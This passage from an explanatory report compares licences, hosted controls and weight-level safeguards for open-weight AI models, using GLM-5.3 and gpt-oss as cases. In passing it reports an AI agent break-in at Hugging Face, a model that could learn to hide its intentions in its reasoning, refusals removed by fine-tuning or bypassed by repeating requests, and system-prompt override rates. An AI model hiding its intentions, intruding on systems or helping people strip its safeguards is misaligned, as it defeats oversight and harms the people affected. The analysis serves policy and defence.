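Licences for code have a much stronger legal basis. Jewitt and colleagues point out that US courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable, and that a French appeal court awarded substantial damages in 2024 for breaches of the GPL. A developer could therefore put use restrictions on its inference code, where copyright is more likely to apply. But users can avoid those restrictions by running the weights with different software, just as they can avoid a filter shipped with the model.

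### Who has agreed to the terms?

Without copyright, the developer needs a contract with the user. Henderson and Lemley describe a 2025 US appeals court decision that distinguished three ways of presenting terms online. Courts generally enforce terms that a person must click to accept. They do not enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. Notices saying that anyone who signs in accepts the terms fall in between.

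The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require users to click to accept the terms, so someone who gets the weights there has probably made a contract. But people regularly upload the same weights elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. For example, someone might accept Meta's terms, fine-tune Llama for school subjects and upload the result without a licence. If the company with the homework helper downloads this version, it has made no contract with Meta, though the uploader may have broken one.

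A 2024 ruling on social media posts suggests how a court might assess whether a licence binds people who download a model. Meta claimed that Bright Data had broken its terms of use by collecting posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the public posts without logging in or having an account subject to the terms.

Even a person who clicked "accept" might have a defence. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law can override it (preemption). A court may therefore refuse to enforce a contract that would create copyright-like rights in material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley say that courts in some parts of the country have become more willing to do this. In the 2024 preprint of *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, they note that no case had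 directly decided how copyright's scope applies to machine-made works, but they expect preemption to cover these works, as it can cover facts.

Henderson and Lemley think some narrow rules against harmful use may be enforceable, while bans on using a model's output to build a competing model face more objections, including from competition law. The rules that matter most for safety may therefore be easier to enforce, at least against people who accepted them.

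### Who would sue?

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, developers had suspended some accounts on their own services, but none had sued for damages or a court order to stop a forbidden use. There were many possible cases. Licences for open image models almost always forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used the models to make such images.

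Cost is a poor explanation, since some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the weakness of the legal case matters more. Developers also have difficulty detecting misuse on private machines. An interviewee in the 2026 report by Stinckwich and colleagues said that courts had not yet rigorously tested RAIL licences, and that the licences could create a "false sense of security".

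Reports about Llama show that a licence ban can do little by itself. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes. If the allegations are true, Meta could object but could not disable copies that people had already downloaded. However, a single case doesn't show how many other organisations avoided military uses because of the licence. A company that wants to stay on good terms with Meta, or whose lawyers check every component of its products, has reasons to comply even if a court might not enforce the terms.

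Public authorities can act without relying on the licence. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which applies whether or not the operators had accepted a developer's terms.

Some legislation nevertheless depends on licences. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, the California AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to put hidden markings in AI-generated content and to require licensees, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add them. A provider who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. For downloaded weights, revoking the licence may make further use unlawful, but it doesn't delete the file or restore the marking.

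### Tracing restrictions through 2 million repositories

Fine-tuning, merging and compression carry a model's abilities into the derivative, but the person who publishes the derivative has to copy the licence. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people do so on Hugging Face.

In October 2025, researchers collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories. They used tags, descriptions and file names to work out which models came from which, producing a family tree with 1,033,781 links. A program then searched each model's licence for language that forbids harmful uses. On 200 licences with checked labels, it found 91% of those with such restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged had them.

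The main analysis began with 1,916 original models that had use restrictions and followed their descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants whose public records still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. If all the original models show a restriction, the fitted curve gives the share left after *h* steps as

(1/2)^(*h*/1.31).

If someone fine-tunes a restricted model, a second person merges the result with another model, and a third compresses the merged version, the compressed model is three steps from the original. On the curve, the share of descendants with a visible restriction halves every 1.31 steps, which gives 59% after one step, about 20% after three, and 2.5% after seven.

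A model can lack a visible restriction because its publisher chose a permissive licence or because its records are incomplete. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the public records were good enough to judge a model's status. They called a model auditable if its own licence was clear and no gap or unresolved conflict among its ancestors left its status in doubt. A model whose permissive licence contradicted its ancestor's restrictions still counted as auditable, because the contradiction was visible in the public records.

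The auditable share was 0.38 after one step. It was above 0.5 at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 0.26 after six steps and 0.09 after seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the share is 0.2 or below, which here is the seventh. With a cut-off of 0.4, the horizon would be one step. The one-step figure matters more for most users, since records are already inadequate for more than 60% of the models made directly from a restricted original.

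The audit's method may overstate how much information is missing. It treats a licence as unknown unless it contains recognisable use restrictions or is on a list of permissive licences, so a model with a readable licence that only forbids commercial use could count as having missing evidence. The audit also covers one platform at one time, so it can't show whether record-keeping is getting better or worse.

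For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. Packages usually list the other packages they need in a machine-readable file. Starting from packages with strong copyleft licences, the team scored how restrictive the licences were on packages that depended on them, from 0 for permissive to 1 for strong copyleft. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 one step along the dependency chain and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.3 and 0.42 through the fifth step.

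Xu and colleagues conclude that restrictions disappear because of how people reuse weights, not because openness always has this effect. The comparison supports that explanation but is too loose to prove it, because the PyPI score measures how strict a licence is, whereas the Hugging Face figures measure whether a restriction is visible. Copyleft also has a longer history, and developers have more reason to expect it to be enforced.

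### What happens when a model goes into an application

Many models end up in applications, which the Hugging Face family tree doesn't cover. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for applications that used popular Hugging Face models. They checked that the code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, then compared the model's licence with the application's.

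They found a licence conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 model-to-application links, or 35.5%. In most of these, the application used a model with use restrictions but had a permissive licence that did not repeat them. Only 0.4% of links from models with specialised AI licences, such as RAIL or the Llama licence, led to an application with the same kind of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. They treated AI licences as requiring applications to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they used EU compatibility rules that were not designed for AI licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. Even if an application's licence omits the model's terms, users may still have to accept them on the developer's official page if the program downloads the weights from there.

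People who share permissively licensed work have a simpler duty: they must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. The 2026 audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD had both.

| Component | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
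| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Well-known organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of them, only seven had both items. Even when a model had the right documents, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved its copyright notice.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the two websites explains much of the gap. GitHub organises projects around files, and developers expect to see one called LICENSE. Hugging Face encourages publishers to choose a licence label for the model card, and many do only that. If so, publishers often leave out the documents more from habit than from a decision to ignore the terms, and changing the upload form might fix many of these omissions.

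All three audits measure records and compliance, not harmful use. Someone could publish a poetry generator without the required licence and harm nobody, and a fraudster could preserve every notice. The audits show that many people who receive a model would not learn its restrictions from the records that come with it, but they don't measure how many would have behaved differently if they had.

### Keeping the terms attached

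Xu and colleagues simulated two main ways that a platform could fill in missing licences. In one, an unlabelled model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. In the other, every model the rule covers must have a declared status, and the platform marks a model as restricted if its status can't be determined from any ancestor. The table shows the average number of steps before the auditable share falls to 0.2 or below.

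| Unlabelled models the platform covers | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance does little at first because many unlabelled models have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Mandatory declarations avoid this problem, but a platform would still have to cover most unlabelled models to make a large difference. The default could also label a model as restricted when its creator wanted no restrictions. In the simulation, a model counts as auditable once it has a declaration, even if the declaration is false.

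Declarations are useful across millions of models only if software can read them. Xu and colleagues suggest recording licences in a standard format inside the weights file, signing the record cryptographically so that others can detect changes, or having platforms keep a register of each model's ancestors. A register would work even if publishers forgot to copy the terms, but it would miss derivatives that people share elsewhere or upload without naming the original.

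Better tools could also help developers who want to comply. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype called LicenseRec that compares the licences of connected components and recommends a compatible licence. It found one for 86.4% of conflicts between models and applications. To resolve most of the rest, the developer would have to choose a different model.

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. Their version would include the use policy in the licence, refer to models and outputs instead of source and object code, and cover legal rights besides copyright. This would remove the contradiction between a permissive licence and a separate use policy. But if copyright doesn't protect the weights, even a better-written licence can't bind someone who never agreed to it. They also suggest that platforms remove models repeatedly linked to misuse, which doesn't require a court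 to enforce the licence.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that strong private terms would let companies block competitors and discourage safety research, and they see no reason why a developer's preferences should have the force of law. A statute could apply to everyone within its jurisdiction, including someone who downloaded an unlabelled, redistributed copy, although the authorities would still have to find out how that person used it.

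## What can hosted access control that a download cannot?

A company that hosts a model has more direct control than a licence provides, because its own computers produce every answer. It can see each request and refuse to process it. When someone runs a downloaded copy, they hold both of these powers instead of the developer.

### Controls that need a server

These controls matter most for work such as finding software flaws, where a program's maintainer and an attacker may send the same request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for its API customers, describes how the company handles such work on two specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

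Hosting lets OpenAI control who uses a model. It reviews each applicant, and an approval covers only a specific person or service, project and model. The most specialised models need a separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the internet addresses that may send requests. OpenAI's server checks for approval before it lets anyone use the model. A downloaded model doesn't go through such a server, so the software runs it for anyone who has the file.

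Identity checks also let a host give different people different versions of a model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that only vetted organisations can use it. A developer who publishes a single set of weights gives everyone the same version.

Monitoring depends on seeing many requests and knowing which ones come from the same person. A question about a software flaw may look harmless unless the same person has asked fifty questions about one hospital's network. OpenAI automatically scans each customer's traffic for suspicious activity and can suspend access when that activity passes a threshold. Many customers run applications with users of their own, so OpenAI encourages them to attach an identifier to each user's requests. It can then cut off one user, after human review and warnings. Without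 identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see users' requests. As Tse and colleagues point out, the developer also cannot trace a known case of misuse back to its source.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, which is one reason people choose to run models themselves. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data. For these customers, it adds checks on individual requests and may stop a reply partway through.

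Users can't remove the input and output filters on a hosted service, and the host can do more than answer or refuse a request. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company introduced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with monitors that sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. A person with a downloaded model could set up the same routing, but someone planning an attack has no reason to.

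To enforce rate limits and bans, a provider must control the processors that run the model and link requests to accounts. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, only the hardware limits how much text they can generate. A ban's effectiveness depends on the provider's identity check, because a banned user may be able to open another account. OpenAI's suspensions can last seven days, and customers who think the company has made a mistake can appeal sooner.

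A host can update a model for all its users at once, or withdraw it by shutting it down. With open weights, a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. The developer can take down its download page, but copies already downloaded keep working. Many users consider this an advantage. Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider can change a hosted model without notice, while a local copy stays the same until its owner replaces it.

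Server-side controls also block legitimate work, as OpenAI acknowledges. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed help investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), safeguards prevented leading US models from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

### Between a hosted service and an open download

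Developers can combine some of these controls with wider access. The first three arrangements below are in order of how much control the developer keeps, from most to least. A staged release can move through any of them.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted researchers | On a server the developer controls | Monitor the work and end access |
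| Hosted fine-tuning | On the provider's server | Inspect the training examples, test the altered model, filter its answers and delete it |
| Gated download | On each approved person's computer | Reject new applicants and withhold later versions |
| Staged release | Depends on the stage | Delay or cancel the next stage |

Even after a developer vets someone, its control over the model depends on where that person uses it. Some safety research requires access to a model's internal calculations, which an ordinary API does not provide. A developer can let approved researchers do this work on its own server and close their accounts later, but if it sends them the weights, it relies on them to keep the file secure.

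Hosted fine-tuning gives customers some of the freedom of open weights. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the result through the API. For example, a law firm could adapt a model to its style of contract without holding the weights. The provider can check the examples for harmful material and compare the model's refusals before and after training. The provider's input and output filters keep working even if the training weakens the refusals.

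A gated download requires users to pass a check before they can get the file. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face that recreates a Z.AI application form, shows the usual steps. A visitor logs in, reads the conditions and requests access, and a person reviews the request before granting it. The reviewer can check who the applicant appears to be, what they say about themselves and whether they accept the terms, but not what they will do with the model.

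The gate works on the first recipient because Hugging Face's server holds the file and can refuse to send it. If a university laboratory passes the review and a student there uploads the weights to another site, people who download them from that site bypass the gate and get a file that works just as well. The developer's list of approved users may still discourage them from sharing the file and help identify the source of a leak. The list is much less useful when there are thousands of approved users, unless each copy carries its own identifying mark.

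A gate is therefore most useful when the approved group is small and its members would lose something by leaking the model. It is also better suited to delaying public access by a few weeks than to preventing it permanently, since one leak is enough to end the restriction.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI used several of these arrangements in August 2026 for GLM-5.3, a language model for programming and other long tasks. The later part of the model's training had included exercises in finding software flaws. According to the *GLM-5.3* documentation (2026), Z.AI expected the model to get better at finding flaws but was surprised by how quickly it improved. The model also began to plan complete attacks that exploited several weaknesses in turn.

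GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests the harder work of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.AI was therefore preparing to publish a model that matched Mythos 5, a restricted model, at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

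The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In a post on X, which Baptista and Chen quote, it said that a select group of partners would get access first and that it would widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, describe three stages:

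1. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings.
2. Z.AI opened hosted access more widely, including through its API.
3. Z.AI published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations.

The second stage began quickly. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), written while the weights were unpublished, lists the model as available through Z.AI's API and through subscriptions starting at $18 a month. So for part of the two weeks, paying customers could use the model on Z.AI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and stop it.

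Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Baptista and Chen also report that Z.AI planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking features for people it had verified. The company can enforce that restriction on its own service, but it could do so for the download only by removing those abilities from the weights before publishing them.

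There is no sign that Z.AI weakened the model's hacking abilities before releasing the weights. Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* model card (2026), published with the weights, lists the same scores on the three hacking tests as the documentation for the hosted service. Z.AI may have reused its earlier results instead of testing the final file, but it advertises the download as having the same abilities. According to Axios, the company acknowledged in an X post that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

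The weights came out in late August and had been downloaded 94,403 times by 2 September, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by an Italian technology company. By then, other people had published several compressed versions, one of which had 74,544 downloads. The model's Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. There may be few fine-tuned versions because training a model with 753 billion weights is expensive. Tse and colleagues expect this cost to limit modification of the largest models to well-resourced groups, but add that one such group can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

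Testing before publication can have a lasting effect if the developer uses the results to change the weights. The model card doesn't disclose what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything in response, so it is hard to tell what the delay achieved. The card also reports no tests of how well the model's refusals survive fine-tuning.

A delay can also give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool, and those repairs last after the weights are public. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, and it keeps a public record of their disclosure. But this work began with GLM-5.2, so not all of it can be attributed to the two-week delay. Two weeks is also little time for the maintainers of hundreds of projects to fix the flaws and for their users to install the fixes.

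Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that Z.AI was, to his knowledge, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later published its risk framework jointly with Z.AI, so it is not a detached observer. DeepLearning.AI contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. The delay gave Z.AI time to find problems, but the company had no comparable control after it published the weights.

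### Comparing a service with its download

The GLM-5.3 scores measure what the model can do. They don't measure how often Z.AI's service blocks harmful requests that a downloaded copy would answer, which is what server-side safeguards are supposed to do. Neither the documentation nor the model card reports this rate.

To measure the effect of hosted controls, a researcher could send the same harmful and harmless requests to the hosted service and to a local copy, then count how many each one answers. Both would have to use the same model version and settings. This is difficult to guarantee from outside, because a provider can change its model without notice, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that filters behind an interface can distort users' impressions of the model itself. If the local copy is compressed, compression could also account for some of the difference, which the researcher could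 check by testing the full weights with and without compression.

A test that asks a hosted model a single round of questions would miss much of what the host does. A host may answer someone's first ten suspicious requests and ban them after the eleventh, so a fair test would have to follow accounts over time. It would also have to count how often the service blocks security professionals doing their jobs.

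### What hubs and hosting companies can still do

A model hub such as Hugging Face or ModelScope stores weights for others to download. A hosting company runs the weights and sells access to the results. Some companies do both, but the two activities allow different kinds of control.

A hub can require people to log in, gate access to a model or remove it from the site. It can also look for dangerous derivatives among uploaded models, which is why Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring public derivatives. GLM-5.3's page links to its known derivatives, so an investigator can start there. But a hub can check only the models people publish. If someone downloads GLM-5.3, removes its refusals and uses it privately, Hugging Face has at most a record of the download. Removing a model from the hub makes it harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have, so removal is most useful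 soon after an upload.

A hosting company has nearly all the powers a developer has over its own service. The cloud company Vultr, which offers GLM-5.3, could verify its customers, screen their requests and close their accounts, even though Z.AI can't do any of this remotely. Customers also deal directly with the host, which makes it much clearer who has accepted a licence. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers who use another developer's model may have to accept that developer's terms as well as Amazon's, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

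These powers are weaker when a customer rents processors and installs the model on them. The cloud company knows who is paying and can end the rental, but it can't ordinarily screen each prompt because it isn't running the model as a service.

Developers can try to influence hosting companies through the licence. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but wrote a new one for GLM-5.3. The main addition, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), applies to companies that offer the model as a service and, together with their affiliates, have revenue of more than $10 billion over any 12 months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use, and Z.AI decides what the review covers. According to noze, the rule exempts finished products with the model built in and services that only pass requests to another host.

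A rule of this kind is easier to enforce than a ban on misuse by the public, because few companies are that large, they advertise the models they offer, and they have lawyers who read licences. But the threshold selects companies by revenue, which is a poor indicator of how carefully they supervise their customers. A small host with no monitoring needs no review. The rule may also serve a commercial purpose, since hosting companies compete with Z.AI's own service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot.

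The security review also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.AI released under the MIT licence. By noze's count, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by 2 September, more than four times as often as the larger model.

### Hosted models are misused too

Keeping a model on a server doesn't prevent misuse. Solaiman and colleagues cite cases in which people used popular chatbots to write malicious code or consulted them in connection with terrorist attacks. A well-designed website can make misuse easier, because using it requires no technical skill. Criminals can also steal customers' API keys, which makes their requests appear to come from an approved customer.

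Tse and colleagues note that customers can use hosted fine-tuning to override a closed model's safeguards, so withholding the weights is not enough to preserve its refusals. A provider that offers fine-tuning without checking the results could end up running an unsafe model for a paying customer.

A host has a chance to notice a problem and correct it. It can cancel a stolen key, delete a fine-tuned model or add a filter after discovering a new kind of attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) compares ChatGPT, where OpenAI is likely to detect and ban an attacker, with GLM-5.2, which an attacker can run locally with no provider watching. What a host learns can also help with open models. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of hosted services to infer how people may be misusing similar models they have downloaded.

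This reply depends on how much misuse hosts detect. OpenAI's guides explain how it monitors and suspends customers but give no figures for how many attackers it catches or how much they accomplish before they are caught. Tse and colleagues observe that even the providers of closed models see little of what people do with the answers. An attacker who spreads a task across several accounts or companies would be harder to recognise, since each host sees only part of the work.

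A ban also achieves less when the same model is available to download. A user whom Z.AI bans can go to another host or run GLM-5.3 privately. Running it privately requires expensive hardware, but compressed versions that appeared within days of the release have already lowered the cost.

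## Does any single part carry the safeguards of the whole?

When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, every copy of the weights included the refusals it had trained into the model, but its monitoring and account bans covered only use on its own servers. Researchers disagree about which kind of safeguard matters more, and so where a developer should put most of its effort.

### The case for looking at the system

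In their paper from the Columbia Convening, Basdevant and colleagues write that safety measures are better viewed as an attribute of the system than as a feature of the model. People who build a product around a model can add safeguards that the model lacks, such as a moderation filter. They can also add risks, for example by connecting the model to tools that let it act on its answers.

The best-known argument for this position concerns misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its main example. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but the email can look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which is never given to the model writing the email, so a developer who wanted the model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write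 emails at all.

Disinformation raises the same problem. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

In these cases, nobody has to trick the model or alter its weights, so better refusal training wouldn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a closed model, an open model or a person wrote it.

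Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to generate them without any context. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Basdevant and colleagues still give such images as an example of inherently risky content. The difference matters little in practice, because many developers block all nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile trade-off, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify.

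### The case for looking at the weights

The opposing argument is that the most important safeguard against dangerous knowledge is to keep it out of the weights, because the weights are the only part of the system sure to reach everyone who has a copy. O'Brien and colleagues write that refusal training and input filters only suppress knowledge, and that suppression can plausibly work only when people use a model through interfaces its developer monitors.

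In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) reply to the argument about context. They separate training a model to follow people's intentions and values, which depends heavily on context, from setting hard limits on what it can do. For example, they would rule out, for every user and every purpose, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. Such a limit doesn't require the model to work out who is asking or why.

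*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

### Where the two views conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify the harm. Nobody proposes to stop phishing by removing emails from the training data, and both sides want models to refuse to make sexual images of children. Similarly, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that data filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

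The two views do conflict over biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that an attacker's real difficulties are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. They say a developer would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering work to be sure it couldn't help an attacker.

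If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, filtering hinders scientists a lot while doing little to stop attackers. The evidence on attackers has changed since they wrote in March 2024, because models have become better at the practical side of laboratory work. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its own models on 350 unpublished questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, and every model scored above the average human baseline of 40%. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. Answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, so these results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim but don't refute it.

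It is less clear how much filtering would hinder scientists. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their scores on general knowledge tests, which suggests that a developer can remove knowledge of a hazardous field without removing knowledge of biology as a whole. But those models were small, and general knowledge tests don't show whether a virologist would still find the model useful.

Hacking is the hardest case for both views. Attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so context matters, and Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the knowledge is also difficult to remove. Once a model is downloaded, its developer cannot see the context that a hosting provider can, and there is not yet a reliable way to leave out only the dangerous part.

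Making each model safe would still leave a gap, because people can combine individually safe models to cause harm.

### Taking gpt-oss apart

OpenAI's gpt-oss release shows how a developer divides safeguards among the components in practice. OpenAI published its two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller needs only 16, so hardware costs prevent fewer people from running a private copy than they do with the largest open models.

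OpenAI has not published the training data for its gpt-oss models, which consists of trillions of tokens of text. Before training, it removed some harmful material, particularly on biosecurity, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. The model card doesn't give the amount removed, and OpenAI's researchers later found that one implementation of such filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

**Weights.** OpenAI trained refusals into the gpt-oss models through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. On OpenAI's standard test, the larger model avoided unsafe output at least 96.7% of the time in every category of forbidden content. On a harder test with longer, more realistic conversations, its scores ranged from 69.2% for advice on non-violent crime to 96.7% for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's hosted o4-mini had similar or lower scores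 in most categories of the harder test, so the open model's refusals, as shipped, were about as good as those of a closed one. However, Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists gpt-oss as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

OpenAI releases the models under Apache 2.0, with a separate two-sentence usage policy. *USAGE POLICY* requires only that users comply with applicable law, which they have to do anyway, so very little protection is lost when a copy circulates without the policy.

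**Code.** OpenAI also published reference code for running the models, software that arranges messages in the format they expect, and example tools, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Neither the announcement nor the model card mentions a content filter in this code. One of the tools lets the model search the web, which could partly undo the filtering of the training data. OpenAI's guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard, are a separate download.

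OpenAI doesn't offer gpt-oss through ChatGPT or its own API. Other companies, including Microsoft (through Azure), Amazon (through AWS) and Databricks, host the models and decide whether to check accounts or monitor use. OpenAI says in its help pages that it receives no data from people who run the models themselves unless they choose to share it. It has a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, so it may hear about misuse from the people affected.

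Someone who takes only the weights therefore gets the effects of the data filter and the safety training, but none of the other safeguards. If they then train out the refusals, the only safeguard left is the model's lack of whatever knowledge the filter kept out. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy as an attacker might to see how dangerous the result would be.

### What OpenAI leaves to deployers

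OpenAI calls its document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems that use the model. It warns that some of these developers will need to add "extra safeguards" to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

OpenAI's most specific instruction to deployers is not to show users a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, without first filtering, moderating or summarising it. This text can contain false or harmful material. OpenAI chose not to train the models to keep their reasoning clean, because its earlier research had found that a model trained that way could learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave. Leaving the reasoning alone makes it more useful to anyone who monitors it, but a deployer with no filter may display material that the final answer would have left out.

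Deployers can also put their own rules in a system prompt, but how well the model follows them depends on its weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it, then tested whether users could override the system prompt.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resists a user's attempt to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

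OpenAI concludes that a deployer may be less able to block an attack on gpt-oss with a system prompt than OpenAI is with its own models. A company could therefore copy every safeguard on OpenAI's service and still get less protection from the system prompt. OpenAI notes that deployers can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter. This is an advantage of open weights, but it takes skill and money that a small company may lack.

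All of this is advice, which deployers are free to ignore.

### What happens when layers disappear

Developers of hosted models usually combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. An example with invented numbers shows why this approach is attractive and how copying affects it.

Suppose a hosted chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests. It has an input filter, refusal training and an output filter, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If the three layers fail independently of one another, the share that gets past all of them is

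0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Suppose a chatbot with refusal training and two filters answers 100 of 100,000 harmful requests. Someone who copies only the weights gets the refusal training but not the filters, so the copy answers 10,000 of the requests, or 10%. If they then train out the refusals, the copy answers all 100,000, a thousand times as many as the original chatbot, even though no layer became less accurate.

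Repeated attempts make the loss worse. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, ten tries have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Against all three layers, ten tries have about a 1% chance. In tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

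Data filtering doesn't fit into this calculation because it makes some answers worse rather than blocking requests. A copy with no refusals might answer all 100,000 requests and still be of little use for the ones that depend on knowledge it never learned, so filtering can still matter after every other layer is gone.

### Why layers tend to fail together

The figure of 0.1% depends on the layers being independent, and they rarely are. The general formula is

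P(all three miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

Suppose 5% of the harmful requests, such as one for a well-written phishing email, look so innocent that every layer misses them. Each layer also misses about 5.3% of the remaining requests, independently of the other layers. Each layer tested alone still misses 10%, but together they miss about 5%, which is 50 times the earlier figure. Almost all of the missed requests are the innocent-looking ones, so a fourth layer of the same kind would hardly help.

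Layers with a common origin can also share a weakness. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so if a company uses one to check the other, both may misread the same request. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open base models, an unresolved flaw in one of those models can cause related failures in all the applications built on it.

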